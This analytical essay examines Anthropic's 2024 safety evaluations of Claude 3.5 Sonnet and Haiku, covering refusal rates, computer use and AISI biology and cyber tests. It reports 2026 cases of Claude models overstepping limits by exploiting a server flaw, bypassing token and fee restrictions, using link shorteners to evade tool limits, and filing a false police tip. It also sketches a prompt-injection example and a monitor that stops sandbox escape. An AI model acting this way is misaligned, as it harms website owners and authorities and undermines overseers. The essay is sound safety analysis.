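Anthropic stated twice in the October addendum that "both models", the upgraded Sonnet and Haiku, had undergone extensive safety evaluations, including tests for biological, cyber and autonomous risks. But it introduced the catastrophic risk evaluations as tests of the upgraded Sonnet, reported results only for that model, and named only that model in the verdict. The launch post's section on Sonnet includes a statement about ASL-2, but its section on Haiku does not.

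Anthropic probably regarded Haiku as covered by the result for the stronger model. If the upgraded Sonnet did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and Haiku was weaker in every relevant respect, then neither did Haiku. This is an inference, since Anthropic did not give that reason in 2024, but it has used the argument openly since. In October 2026, Anthropic reasoned on its Transparency Hub that because Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed its higher threshold for AI research, the much less capable Claude Haiku 5.5 had not crossed it either.

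The strength of the argument for Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on the risk, and for CBRN it is fairly strong. Haiku answered 41.6% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, against 65.0% for the upgraded Sonnet. It scored well below Opus and about the same as Claude 3 Sonnet (40.4%). GPQA doesn't test weapons knowledge, but a model this much weaker at science is unlikely to be more helpful for making a weapon.

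Haiku was close to the upgraded Sonnet on autonomy, scoring within four points of it on the internal coding evaluation and ten points above June Sonnet. The full tests of Opus can't show that Haiku was below the autonomy threshold, because Haiku scored almost twice as high as Opus. That conclusion therefore depends on how far the upgraded Sonnet was from the threshold, which Anthropic did not publish. However, Haiku's lower scores on TAU-bench suggest that it was less able than the Sonnets at long tasks outside programming.

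Cyber is harder to judge because Anthropic published no CTF scores for either model. The upgraded Sonnet was likely also better at CTFs, given its lead in general coding.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a model that is weaker overall is weaker at each dangerous task, which is not always true. In 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-tier model it had released at ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored lower on most of the biology tests. On one long virology task it scored 0.17 against Sonnet 4's 0.58, but on another it scored 0.76 against 0.60. In 2026, according to Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it was less capable on most tests. Neither exception changed Anthropic's conclusion about the model's safeguards, but Anthropic found them by testing the small models and examining the results for each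 task.

Claude 3.5 Haiku differed from the upgraded Sonnet in more than size. Its training data ran to July 2024, three months later than the Sonnet's. This small difference is unlikely to matter for catastrophic risk, but it is one more reason to test Haiku directly rather than infer its risk from the Sonnet's results.

Anthropic's evaluation of Haiku 4.5 shows how a small model can be tested directly. The company ran only automated tests, with no human participants, and did not ask governments to test the model before release because it was not at the frontier. It still tested several versions, including helpful-only ones, and published the results of the version that scored highest on most tests. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of the hard software problems, below the 50% limit, and 15 of 32 professional-level CTFs, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic could have published a similar page for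 Claude 3.5 Haiku with modest effort, assuming it ran the tests it described.

Anthropic's main documents on the release don't single out Claude 3.5 Haiku in any statement about ASLs, but three general statements cover it. Version 2.0 of the RSP required all of Anthropic's models to meet at least the ASL-2 Standard. On the day that policy took effect, a week before Anthropic announced Haiku, the company said that all its models operated under ASL-2. The clearest statement came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and said that until then it had deployed all its models, which by then had included Haiku for months, under ASL-2.

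These statements establish which safeguards Claude 3.5 Haiku had, but not whether Anthropic had found them sufficient. A model's safeguards do not prove what its tests found. For example, Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the finding is missing.

### The fall in refusals

The upgraded Sonnet refused fewer harmful requests than June Sonnet. On toxic prompts from WildChat, correct refusals fell from 96.4% to 89.2%, so the share of toxic prompts the model failed to refuse tripled. Anthropic also measured mistaken refusals on harmless WildChat prompts and on XSTest, a set of questions designed to identify overly cautious models.

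| | June Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat prompts correctly refused | 96.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Harmless WildChat prompts wrongly refused | 11.0% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| XSTest questions wrongly refused | 1.7% | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Much of the change looks like a tradeoff. The upgraded Sonnet wrongly refused about half as many harmless WildChat prompts as its predecessor, and a model that is more willing to answer in general will also answer more toxic prompts. But that doesn't explain all of the change, because the upgraded Sonnet refused more often than its predecessor on XSTest.

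The drop is relevant to how the released model handled everyday abuse and, to some extent, to ASL-2, whose required protections include training a model to refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic's other measurements do not show a general decline. Its testers tried to get harmful answers in fourteen policy areas and six languages, and found overall harm rates slightly better than June Sonnet's. Human raters comparing the two models for harmlessness preferred the upgraded one 48% of the time.

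Capability tests are supposed to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, so the fall in refusals of toxic WildChat prompts from 96.4% to 89.2% is no evidence that the upgraded Sonnet knew more about weapons. The fall is also weak evidence of how the model responded to questions about weapons, because ordinary users wrote the WildChat prompts, and presumably very few of them were planning an attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results varied with the choice of prompts. It refused 88.0% of toxic WildChat prompts, but when Anthropic tested it again in 2025 with single requests that violated its usage policy, 99.72% of the responses were harmless. In longer conversations, it failed up to 25% of the time in certain risk areas.

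Fewer refusals could also have raised the upgraded Sonnet's scores in October. If Anthropic ran some CBRN tests on the ordinary version of the model and did not correct for refusals, part of the reported improvement might have come from a greater willingness to answer rather than more knowledge. In June, Anthropic guarded against this by measuring refusals by topic, including on the most dangerous queries, but it reported no such measurement for the upgraded Sonnet.

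## Did computer use change the risk assessment?

Anthropic concluded that computer use did not change the risk assessment. The upgraded Sonnet could operate a computer from screenshots, and in the October addendum Anthropic wrote that "at this level of capability" its existing threat models and tests adequately captured the risks. It gave three short arguments, one each for CBRN, cyber and autonomy, and called them preliminary. It reported no test in which the model used a screen to attempt a dangerous task.

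The conclusion was reasonable in October 2024, when the model failed most of a set of everyday tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. But the three arguments depended more on the model's limits in science, hacking and programming than on its failures on those tasks, and later models have passed some of those limits.

### From screenshot to click

A language model can't press a key or move a mouse. It can only write out a command, which a separate program then carries out. Computer use is a loop between the two:

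1. The developer's program gives the model a task and a screenshot.
2. The model interprets the image and decides what to do next.
3. It proposes an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text.
4. The program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

In one of Anthropic's published examples, a user wants to enter a list of companies into a vendor form. A spreadsheet, the form and a search portal are open in three browser tabs. The model reads the form's fields and checks the spreadsheet, which has no email addresses. It looks up the first company in the portal, returns to the form and fills in one field at a time. The user has told it to click submit, check that the form went through and move on to the next company.

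To click in the right place, the model has to count how many pixels across and down the cursor must move. Anthropic's launch post, *Developing a computer use model*, calls training this skill critical. Anthropic trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training. The company was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model would also correct itself and try again when something went wrong.

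The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still slow at using a computer and made many mistakes. It saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between them. It also had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta and advised them to start with low-risk tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku launched without image input, so it could not read screenshots, and the assessment of computer use covered only the upgraded Sonnet.

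### The OSWorld results

OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, such as editing a document, changing a system setting or moving information between programs. Each task starts with the computer in a preset state, and a script checks the result. Anthropic gave the model only screenshots, though some testers also provide a text description of the buttons and menus on the screen.

The upgraded Sonnet solved 14.9% of the tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps. When Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed up to 50 steps, the score rose to 22%. People solve 72.36%. The next-best model working from screenshots scored 7.7% according to one of Anthropic's two launch-day posts and 7.8% according to the other.

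The ± figures are the margins of the 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points. Anthropic did not list the number of tasks in each category, so the task counts shown are inferred from the scores and intervals.

| Category | Tasks (inferred) | Up to 15 steps | Up to 50 steps | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 54.2% ± 19.9 | 41.7% ± 19.7 | 75.00% |
| Office | 117 | 7.7% ± 4.8 | 17.9% ± 6.9 | 71.79% |
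| Daily | 78 | 16.7% ± 8.3 | 24.4% ± 9.5 | 70.51% |
| Professional | 49 | 24.5% ± 12.0 | 40.8% ± 13.8 | 73.47% |
| Workflow | 101 | 7.9% ± 5.3 | 10.9% ± 6.1 | 73.27% |
| Overall | 369 | 14.9% ± 3.6 | 22% ± 4.2 | 72.36% |

The model did worse on the operating-system tasks when it had more steps, but there were too few tasks for this to mean much. The number of tasks can be calculated from the interval. For a success rate p on n tasks, a standard 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. Here p is 0.542 and the interval extends 0.199 each way, so n = 1.96² × 0.542 × 0.458 / 0.199², or about 24. The model therefore solved 13 of 24 tasks in the first run and 10 of 24 in the second. Chance could easily account for a difference of three tasks. The new prompt could also have hurt on a few tasks, or the model might have used its extra steps to undo something it had already got right.

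The evidence for the overall rise, from 55 to 81 solved tasks out of 369, is stronger. The seven-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The two changes raised the number of solved tasks by nearly half without retraining, which illustrates how much elicitation can matter.

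The workflow tasks are the most relevant to risk because they involve several applications, as most serious attempts to misuse computer use would. People found them no harder than the other tasks, but the model solved only 11 of about 101, even with 50 steps.

### Three arguments for leaving the assessment unchanged

All three arguments rest on Anthropic's view that computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has and does not add much to them. If that is right, tests of those skills should still detect a dangerous model, and computer use matters mostly for ordinary harms such as spam.

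Anthropic concluded that computer use alone was unlikely to raise CBRN risk much "without sufficient performance on knowledge and skills evaluations". It reasoned that a model contributes to extreme weapons risks through its knowledge and skills, which Anthropic already tested, and that computer use adds to neither.

That condition is the premise specific to 2024. It concerns what the model knew about weapons, so even perfect computer use would not have invalidated the argument. But once a model does have the knowledge, computer use could help a user act on it, for instance by operating specialist software or dealing with suppliers' websites. Anthropic did not say what level of performance it would have considered sufficient.

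The condition held for a few more months, until the precautionary ASL-3 launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement, which described the new deployment measures as narrowly targeted at CBRN weapons. Anthropic could no longer dismiss the contribution of computer use because the model knew too little.

**Cyber.** Here Anthropic made three claims:

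1. Computer use probably allows little that existing tools do not already allow.
2. It may help novices, who could have the model run attack scripts through a graphical interface.
3. People who need that much help probably lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack.

The first claim depends least on the model's ability in 2024. Skilled attackers work mostly with typed commands, which models could already use and which are faster and more reliable than clicking through menus. There are exceptions, such as an old business program that can only be operated through its menus, but they are unlikely to decide whether an attack is catastrophic.

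The third claim is much more fragile, because it assumes that the user has to supply the missing knowledge. A model that can find a weakness, choose a tool and fix its own mistakes supplies that knowledge itself, so a novice only has to give it a goal. The claim was therefore true only while the model was bad at hacking. Computer use makes a model that is good at hacking easier for an unskilled person to use, although it does not improve the model's hacking ability.

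**Autonomy.** Anthropic tested software engineering skills as a stand-in for autonomy, and argued that visual computer use did not seem to be "on the critical path" to those skills. It concluded that the existing coding tests were still enough to rule out ASL-3 autonomy.

The step about coding is mostly right, since programmers work largely with text that a model can read and edit directly. The upgraded Sonnet scored well on coding benchmarks while it was still poor at using a screen. Anthropic's launch post did suggest using computer use to build and test software, and the coding company Replit was using it to check apps while they were being built. This is a partial counterexample, but a model can become very good at programming without such help.

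The inference from coding ability to general autonomy is weaker. A model trying to gather resources and survive in the real world might need to open accounts, rent servers and make payments, often on websites designed for people. Computer use could help a great deal with those tasks even if it doesn't help with coding. Once a model passes the coding tests, the direct tests of autonomy that follow should therefore include a browser.

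None of the three arguments depended on the model being bad at computer use, though its low OSWorld score was an additional reason for reassurance. The arguments were sound for a model that was also too weak in the underlying skills, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would need to do more research on its threat models and tests as computer use improved.

### Misuse and prompt injection

Anthropic took the less extreme risks more seriously. Its safety teams looked for ways in which people might abuse the feature, and in the addendum Anthropic named four:

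- creating accounts on a large scale
- distributing content on a large scale
- getting around age checks
- filling in forms abusively

It considered none of these imminent, noting that the model was less reliable than a person. That is only partly reassuring, because spam does not require reliability. Someone who wants 1,000 fake accounts needs about 5,000 attempts with a tool that works one time in five. Whether they bother depends on the cost of each attempt and whether a simple script would be cheaper, as it often would have been in 2024.

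Anthropic built classifiers, programs that identify when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring. The feature launched two weeks before the 2024 US elections, so Anthropic also monitored election-related requests. It steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. These measures were mainly a defence against deliberate misuse.

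Prompt injection is a different problem, since the user may be the victim. An attacker feeds the model instructions that change what it does. Suppose a user asks the model to find the cheapest printer on a shopping site, and a seller has added a line to a product page telling AI assistants to open the user's email and forward the latest message. The line appears in the same screenshot as the prices, and the model has to treat it as part of the page, not as an instruction from the user.

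Anthropic trained both October models on such attacks and tested them on its own collection of examples, but it published no success rates. It described the improvement as a better ability to recognize hostile prompts "from a user". Computer use creates a somewhat different problem, because the hostile prompt can come from a third party, like the seller in the example, while the user's request is innocent.

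It also recommended four precautions for developers that do not rely on the model spotting the attack. Running the model in a dedicated virtual machine keeps a hijacked model away from the rest of the computer. Limiting its access to sensitive data reduces what an attacker could steal. Restricting it to the websites a task requires limits the pages that could carry an attack and the places where stolen data could go. Finally, a person can approve sensitive actions before the model takes them. These precautions are sensible, but each makes the feature less convenient, and developers could ignore them all.

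### The case for releasing it early

Anthropic said publicly that it was "likely better" to introduce computer use while its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards. It expected future models to need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and thought computer use might make their risks worse. Releasing the feature early would let Anthropic start working on the safety problems before the stakes were too high, instead of first adding computer use to a much more dangerous model.

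The argument is persuasive if problems with a weak model resemble those with a strong one, and if the company learns from them before the strong one arrives. Anthropic had about seven months before it launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had made some progress by then, since the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes safety evaluations specifically for computer use.

But in February 2026, the news site The Decoder reported on a problem described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model controlled a screen in pilot tests, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. It concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical interfaces with windows and buttons). The older Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same tests.

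The three arguments of 2024 were about whether computer use made the model more capable. They left out the risk that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation might carry it out when working through a screen. Early release may have helped Anthropic discover this gap eventually, but not before models with stronger weapons knowledge were in use.

### What has happened since

Computer use has improved greatly on short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark. An unofficial wiki, jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, lists 85.0% for the later Claude Fable 5. The revision makes a direct comparison with the earlier 14.9% inexact, but the increase is large enough that the trend is clear. Both scores are above the 72.36% that people achieved on the original benchmark.

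Longer tasks are still difficult for models. The new benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. One requires the model to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading messy receipts, checking emails and bank records, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Partway through, a new email changes what the model has to do. Opus 4.8, the best of the models tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full with up to 500 steps, and scored 54.8% with credit for partial progress.

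The failures have changed too. XLANG Lab found that the models could operate the interface well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. In 2024 the model's clumsiness limited the harm it could do, whereas an agent that clicks accurately but guesses instead of asking can do more damage.

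Anthropic now routinely tests computer use for misuse. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

In 2024, Anthropic used classifiers to look for harmful use by customers. It has since also begun to monitor what models do on their own initiative. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

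The need for such monitoring became clearer in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed that summer.

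IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model left the name and contact fields empty and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although it had seen nobody.

All four abuses on the 2024 list begin with a person who wants to do something harmful, whereas the 2026 cases involve actions that nobody asked for. A false police tip is much like "abusive form filling" but without a malicious user, so a classifier that looks for one could easily miss it. The coding tests would not have caught it either, because they measure whether a model can finish a task, not whether it respects a restriction while doing so.

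Harmless signs of this appeared at the launch. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic described these as amusing errors, which was fair for a model that could do so little. The 2026 cases are more serious because the models were far more capable and were acting on other people's real websites.

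Not all of the 2026 cases are evidence about computer use in the narrow sense. In the link-shortening cases, for example, the model used a tool that fetches pages directly, without a screen. These cases are evidence about what happens when a model can act on the internet by any means. Anthropic's response also covered more than computer use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a stricter form of its 2024 advice to developers, which was to let the model reach only the websites it needs.

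## What did the UK and US institutes find in biology and cyber?

The institutes found only a small difference between the upgraded Sonnet and June Sonnet in biology and in cyber. In biology, the upgraded model did worse than human experts on most of the tests that US AISI published. In cyber, it solved nearly all the challenges that UK AISI rated as suitable for a technical person new to security, and about a third of those at the next level. Anthropic gave no scores of this kind in the October addendum. But the institutes used their own tests, so their results don't show how the model did on Anthropic's.

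### The shared method

US AISI and UK AISI had access to the model for a limited period before its release. Each ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They first ran a development set of practice tasks, read the model's attempts, and changed the prompts or testing environment where these seemed to be holding the model back. They then ran the full set. Using separate sets matters because if testers tune an agent on the tasks they later score, the scores may reflect that tuning. The separation wasn't perfect, since staff also fixed a few bugs they found in the full set.

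In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent in a loop like the one for computer use, but it proposed typed commands and got back their output instead of screenshots. The loop ended when the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools were basic: a command line, Python, a file editor and, for cyber tasks, a program that helps read compiled software.

The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three reference models: June Sonnet, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets, which could exaggerate the Sonnets' lead over OpenAI's models but should affect the comparison between the two Sonnets much less. They considered this the cautious choice because it made them less likely to miss a dangerous advance.

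They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and acknowledged that users with more time would probably get better results from the model. The scores are therefore closer to a lower limit on the model's abilities than an upper one.

The error bars show one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model solves 13 of 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7.4 percentage points. The true value falls within one standard error of the measured score only about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic's 95% intervals for computer use were almost twice as wide for the same amount of data.

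These error bars mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the set. Both Sonnets were tested on the same tasks, so comparing which ones each model solved is more informative than checking whether their error bars overlap.

### Biology: five sets of questions

The published biology results come from US AISI alone. It used LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research, divided into eight categories. US AISI preferred this to a test of textbook knowledge because models already performed at or near expert level on many such tests, so a slightly higher score would have meant little. Its main results cover five of the categories, which contain 1,166 questions.

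| Question set | Questions | What the model has to do | Software tools | Upgraded Sonnet compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | Yes | Slightly better |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Work through multi-step plans for joining and copying DNA | Yes | Significantly weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Troubleshoot laboratory procedures | No | Significantly weaker |
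| FigQA | 181 | Interpret figures from research papers | No | Significantly weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret tables from research papers | No | Similar |

LAB-Bench normally lets people and models decline to answer a question. US AISI made the models choose an answer every time and counted the share they got right. The experts, who had PhD-level training, had taken the test earlier under the normal rules, so US AISI gave them the credit that a random guess would have earned on each question they skipped. Suppose an expert skips 20 of 100 four-option questions and gets 68 of the rest right. The adjusted score is 68 + 20 × 0.25, or 73%. (The numbers are invented.)

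US AISI also ran the test under the original rules, without tools. The models generally attempted fewer questions than the experts and were less accurate on those they attempted, so their lower scores were not just a result of skipping questions. However, the experts had software for some of these questions and the models did not.

Because of that difference in equipment, US AISI gave the models tools for its main results on sequences and cloning. The tools were Python and packages for analysing sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts). It then repeated both sets of questions without the tools. On sequences, the tools significantly improved the scores of the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, and raised the upgraded Sonnet's score above those of the experts and all three reference models. This makes sense because many sequence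 questions require exact counting and matching over long strings of letters, which a short program does more reliably than a language model.

US AISI found no clear effect on cloning, but with 33 questions it could have detected only a large one. At a score of around 50%, the standard error is about 9 points for 33 questions and 2 points for 600.

US AISI and UK AISI's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that, without tools, the upgraded Sonnet was broadly level with the reference models. It had a clear lead only when it could write and run code. This suggests that the upgrade improved the model's use of software for biology more than its knowledge of biology. Anthropic had reported gains in both knowledge and skills, but on different tests, so both findings can be right.

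### How much reassurance do the biology results offer?

US AISI tested ordinary research skills rather than knowledge of biological weapons. It thought the sequence, cloning and protocol questions might be the most relevant to risk, since work with dangerous organisms involves the same techniques. The weak results on cloning and protocols are somewhat reassuring, because a person relying on the model for those tasks would often get bad advice.

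However, the comparison with experts is of limited use for judging the RSP's weapons threshold, which concerned help for people with only a basic technical background. A model that performs worse than someone with a PhD can still greatly help someone without one. Also, a model that beats experts at multiple-choice questions about sequences may not help anyone complete an experiment. US AISI recommended open-ended questions, which a model can't answer by eliminating the wrong options, and studies in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with and without a model.

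According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, a model first beat biology PhDs on the institute's private set of open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. By the middle of that year, a model had beaten experts at troubleshooting experiments. UK AISI did not name either model. Yet US AISI found that the upgraded Sonnet, one of the strongest models available in late 2024, did much worse than experts at troubleshooting.

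The tests may explain the difference. UK AISI's questions were hard enough that its experts scored only 38% on the biology set and 44% on biology troubleshooting, and each institute used different experts. Whether a model scores below human experts therefore depends a good deal on the choice of questions and experts. I would put more weight on the comparison between models, because they took the same test in the same conditions.

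In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that models have since come close to the maximum score or passed human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, including the cloning questions, though they repeat an earlier warning about the quality of the human baseline. They call the original's multiple-choice format a concession that made marking easier. Most of their new questions are open-ended, and some require the model to find the right paper or database entry first. The new cloning tasks require the model to design a whole procedure, which a program then checks. Across the models and task families they compared, accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the original.

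### UK AISI's cyber challenges

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Security experts wrote 32 of them privately, and 15 came from CSAW, a competition run by students at New York University. Expert reviewers rated each challenge by the level of skill that a person would need to solve it:

- A technical non-expert has some technical expertise but little or no knowledge of security. UK AISI gives a software engineer as an example.
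- An apprentice has worked in security for one to three years.
- A practitioner has three to ten years of experience.
- An expert is a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas.

The scale has two higher levels, for the abilities of nation states, but UK AISI had no challenges that hard. Most of its challenges were at the lowest two levels. The scores are Pass@10.

| Level | Challenges | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | GPT-4o |
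|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |

The seven-point lead at apprentice level is a difference of one challenge, since 36% of 14 is five and 29% is four. The standard error on a score of five out of 14 is about 13 percentage points. At the lower level, the upgraded Sonnet solved 26 challenges and June Sonnet about 24. The gap between either Sonnet and GPT-4o is much harder to attribute to chance. Every model failed three challenges rated at practitioner level or above.

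UK AISI also broke the results down by skill. The upgraded Sonnet's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws at the non-expert level, where it solved 14 of 17 challenges (82%) and June Sonnet solved 10 (59%). The two were about equal at finding flaws at that level. In network operations, the upgraded Sonnet solved 72% of the 18 non-expert challenges, compared with 61% for June Sonnet, but it solved none of the four harder ones. It also failed all eight challenges that required apprentice-level skill or more in planning or carrying out an attack. One challenge can count towards several skills, so these results aren't independent.

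The models scored slightly lower on the private challenges than on the public ones, possibly because they had seen solutions to some public challenges during training. But UK AISI had too few challenges to be sure, and the private ones tested a different mix of skills. UK AISI concluded that its overall findings did not depend on the models having seen solutions.

Experts then worked with the upgraded Sonnet on three challenges, giving it hints or correcting its course when it got stuck. It solved none of them:

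- On the hardest, it consistently found two of the three flaws, but showed no sign of being able to exploit the one involving cryptography, even with extra hints.
- On another, it sometimes suggested the right flaw. When the expert supplied the correct strategy and part of the code, it still couldn't produce a working exploit.
- On the last, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out.

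The model was better at working out what to do than at carrying it out. A novice would probably have got stuck where the model did. A skilled attacker might have been able to continue from there, but would have needed the model less. Three challenges are too few to show a general pattern, but the result fits Anthropic's argument that in 2024 an unskilled user still lacked much of what an extreme attack would need.

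### US AISI's Cybench results

US AISI used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The benchmark measures difficulty by first solve time, the time that passed in the competition before any human team solved the challenge, which ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In one challenge with a first solve time of 52 minutes, the model has to notice login details left in a website's code and then get past a faulty check on one-time passwords.

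US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) at least once, while the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The official summary does not name the best reference model, but the results for individual challenges show that o1-preview and the June Sonnet tied at 14, one more than the upgraded Sonnet.

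| First human solve time | Challenges | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 to 75 minutes | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Over 75 minutes | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (Pass@10) | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Average over all attempts (Pass@1) | 40 | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 19.0% ± 5.4 |

No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. The upgraded Sonnet solved the 75-minute challenge in two of its ten attempts. First solve time is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the competitions differed in team size and one counted only its top eight teams. Still, the upgraded Sonnet did much better on the challenges that human teams had solved fastest. It solved nine of the 11 fastest, four of the next 13 and none of the other 16.

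June Sonnet solved its extra challenge once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the order of the two Sonnets could easily have been reversed. Over all 400 attempts, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded 106 times and June Sonnet 101 times.

Cybench was also poorly suited to detecting a modest improvement, because all four models solved the same 12 challenges and all four failed the same 25. Their Pass@10 scores could differ on only the remaining three.

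The test setup affected scores more than the upgrade did. Zhang and colleagues allowed June Sonnet one attempt of up to 15 steps. It solved 17.5% of the challenges, none of which had a first solve time above 11 minutes. In US AISI's tests, the same model averaged 25.3% per attempt. US AISI allowed more steps, used different tools and fixed bugs in some challenges, so several changes probably contributed to the eight-point rise. The upgrade from June Sonnet added about one point. Reducing the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's score by less than a point, but a limit of 15 lowered every model's score significantly.

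Zhang and colleagues found that the best setup also depends on the model. With three attempts, June Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20% when they gave it a fuller version of the command line, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. Given one attempt at each challenge, Claude 3 Opus solved four and June Sonnet solved seven. This difference is a rough public measure of the cyber gain that Anthropic mentioned in June without giving a score.

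### How large was the step from June to October?

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, for which they tested both Sonnets again. This time the upgraded Sonnet scored higher on Cybench, with 35% to June Sonnet's 32.5%. Their averages per attempt were 29.8% and 26.2%. The institutes cautioned that their error bars did not account for changes in the agent's design.

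UK AISI's results also changed. In the joint test report, published in November, it named four challenges that the upgraded Sonnet solved and June Sonnet did not. In December, June Sonnet solved at least three of them, including the only one at apprentice level. The upgraded Sonnet improved too, solving six of what were now 13 apprentice challenges (46%) and one practitioner-level challenge that o1 failed. Much of the apparent difference between the Sonnets in the first round was therefore due to luck or the setup.

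The upgraded Sonnet was probably a little better than June Sonnet at cyber tasks. It scored higher on most measures, and it led by more than one or two challenges in exploiting flaws at the non-expert level. But the improvement was small compared with the one in ordinary programming, where the upgraded model led by nearly 16 points on SWE-bench Verified. The institutes can't rule out a moderate improvement in cyber, because they had few challenges at the level where the two models might have differed.

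A small improvement over June Sonnet is reassuring about the release, since anyone could already use June Sonnet. It doesn't show that either model was safe, because that depends on what the models could do in absolute terms. In cyber, they could do beginner-level tasks and occasionally succeeded at the next level.

### Cybench and the skill levels since 2024

The o1 model solved 45% of Cybench in December 2024, including three cryptography challenges that none of the reference models could solve. By 2026 the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing the strongest models. The website AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges within 30 attempts, and that Claude Mythos then solved them all on the first attempt. Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated in the system card for Opus 4.6.

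UK AISI kept its skill levels and added harder challenges. It reports that the best models succeeded at apprentice-level challenges less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time by late 2025. The later figure is an average over attempts, a stricter measure than the Pass@10 score of 36% for the upgraded Sonnet, so the improvement since October 2024 is larger than comparing those two figures suggests. In 2025, UK AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level challenge. Two weeks of work on the agent's tools and instructions raised one model's score by nearly ten points, which again shows how much a result can depend on the setup.

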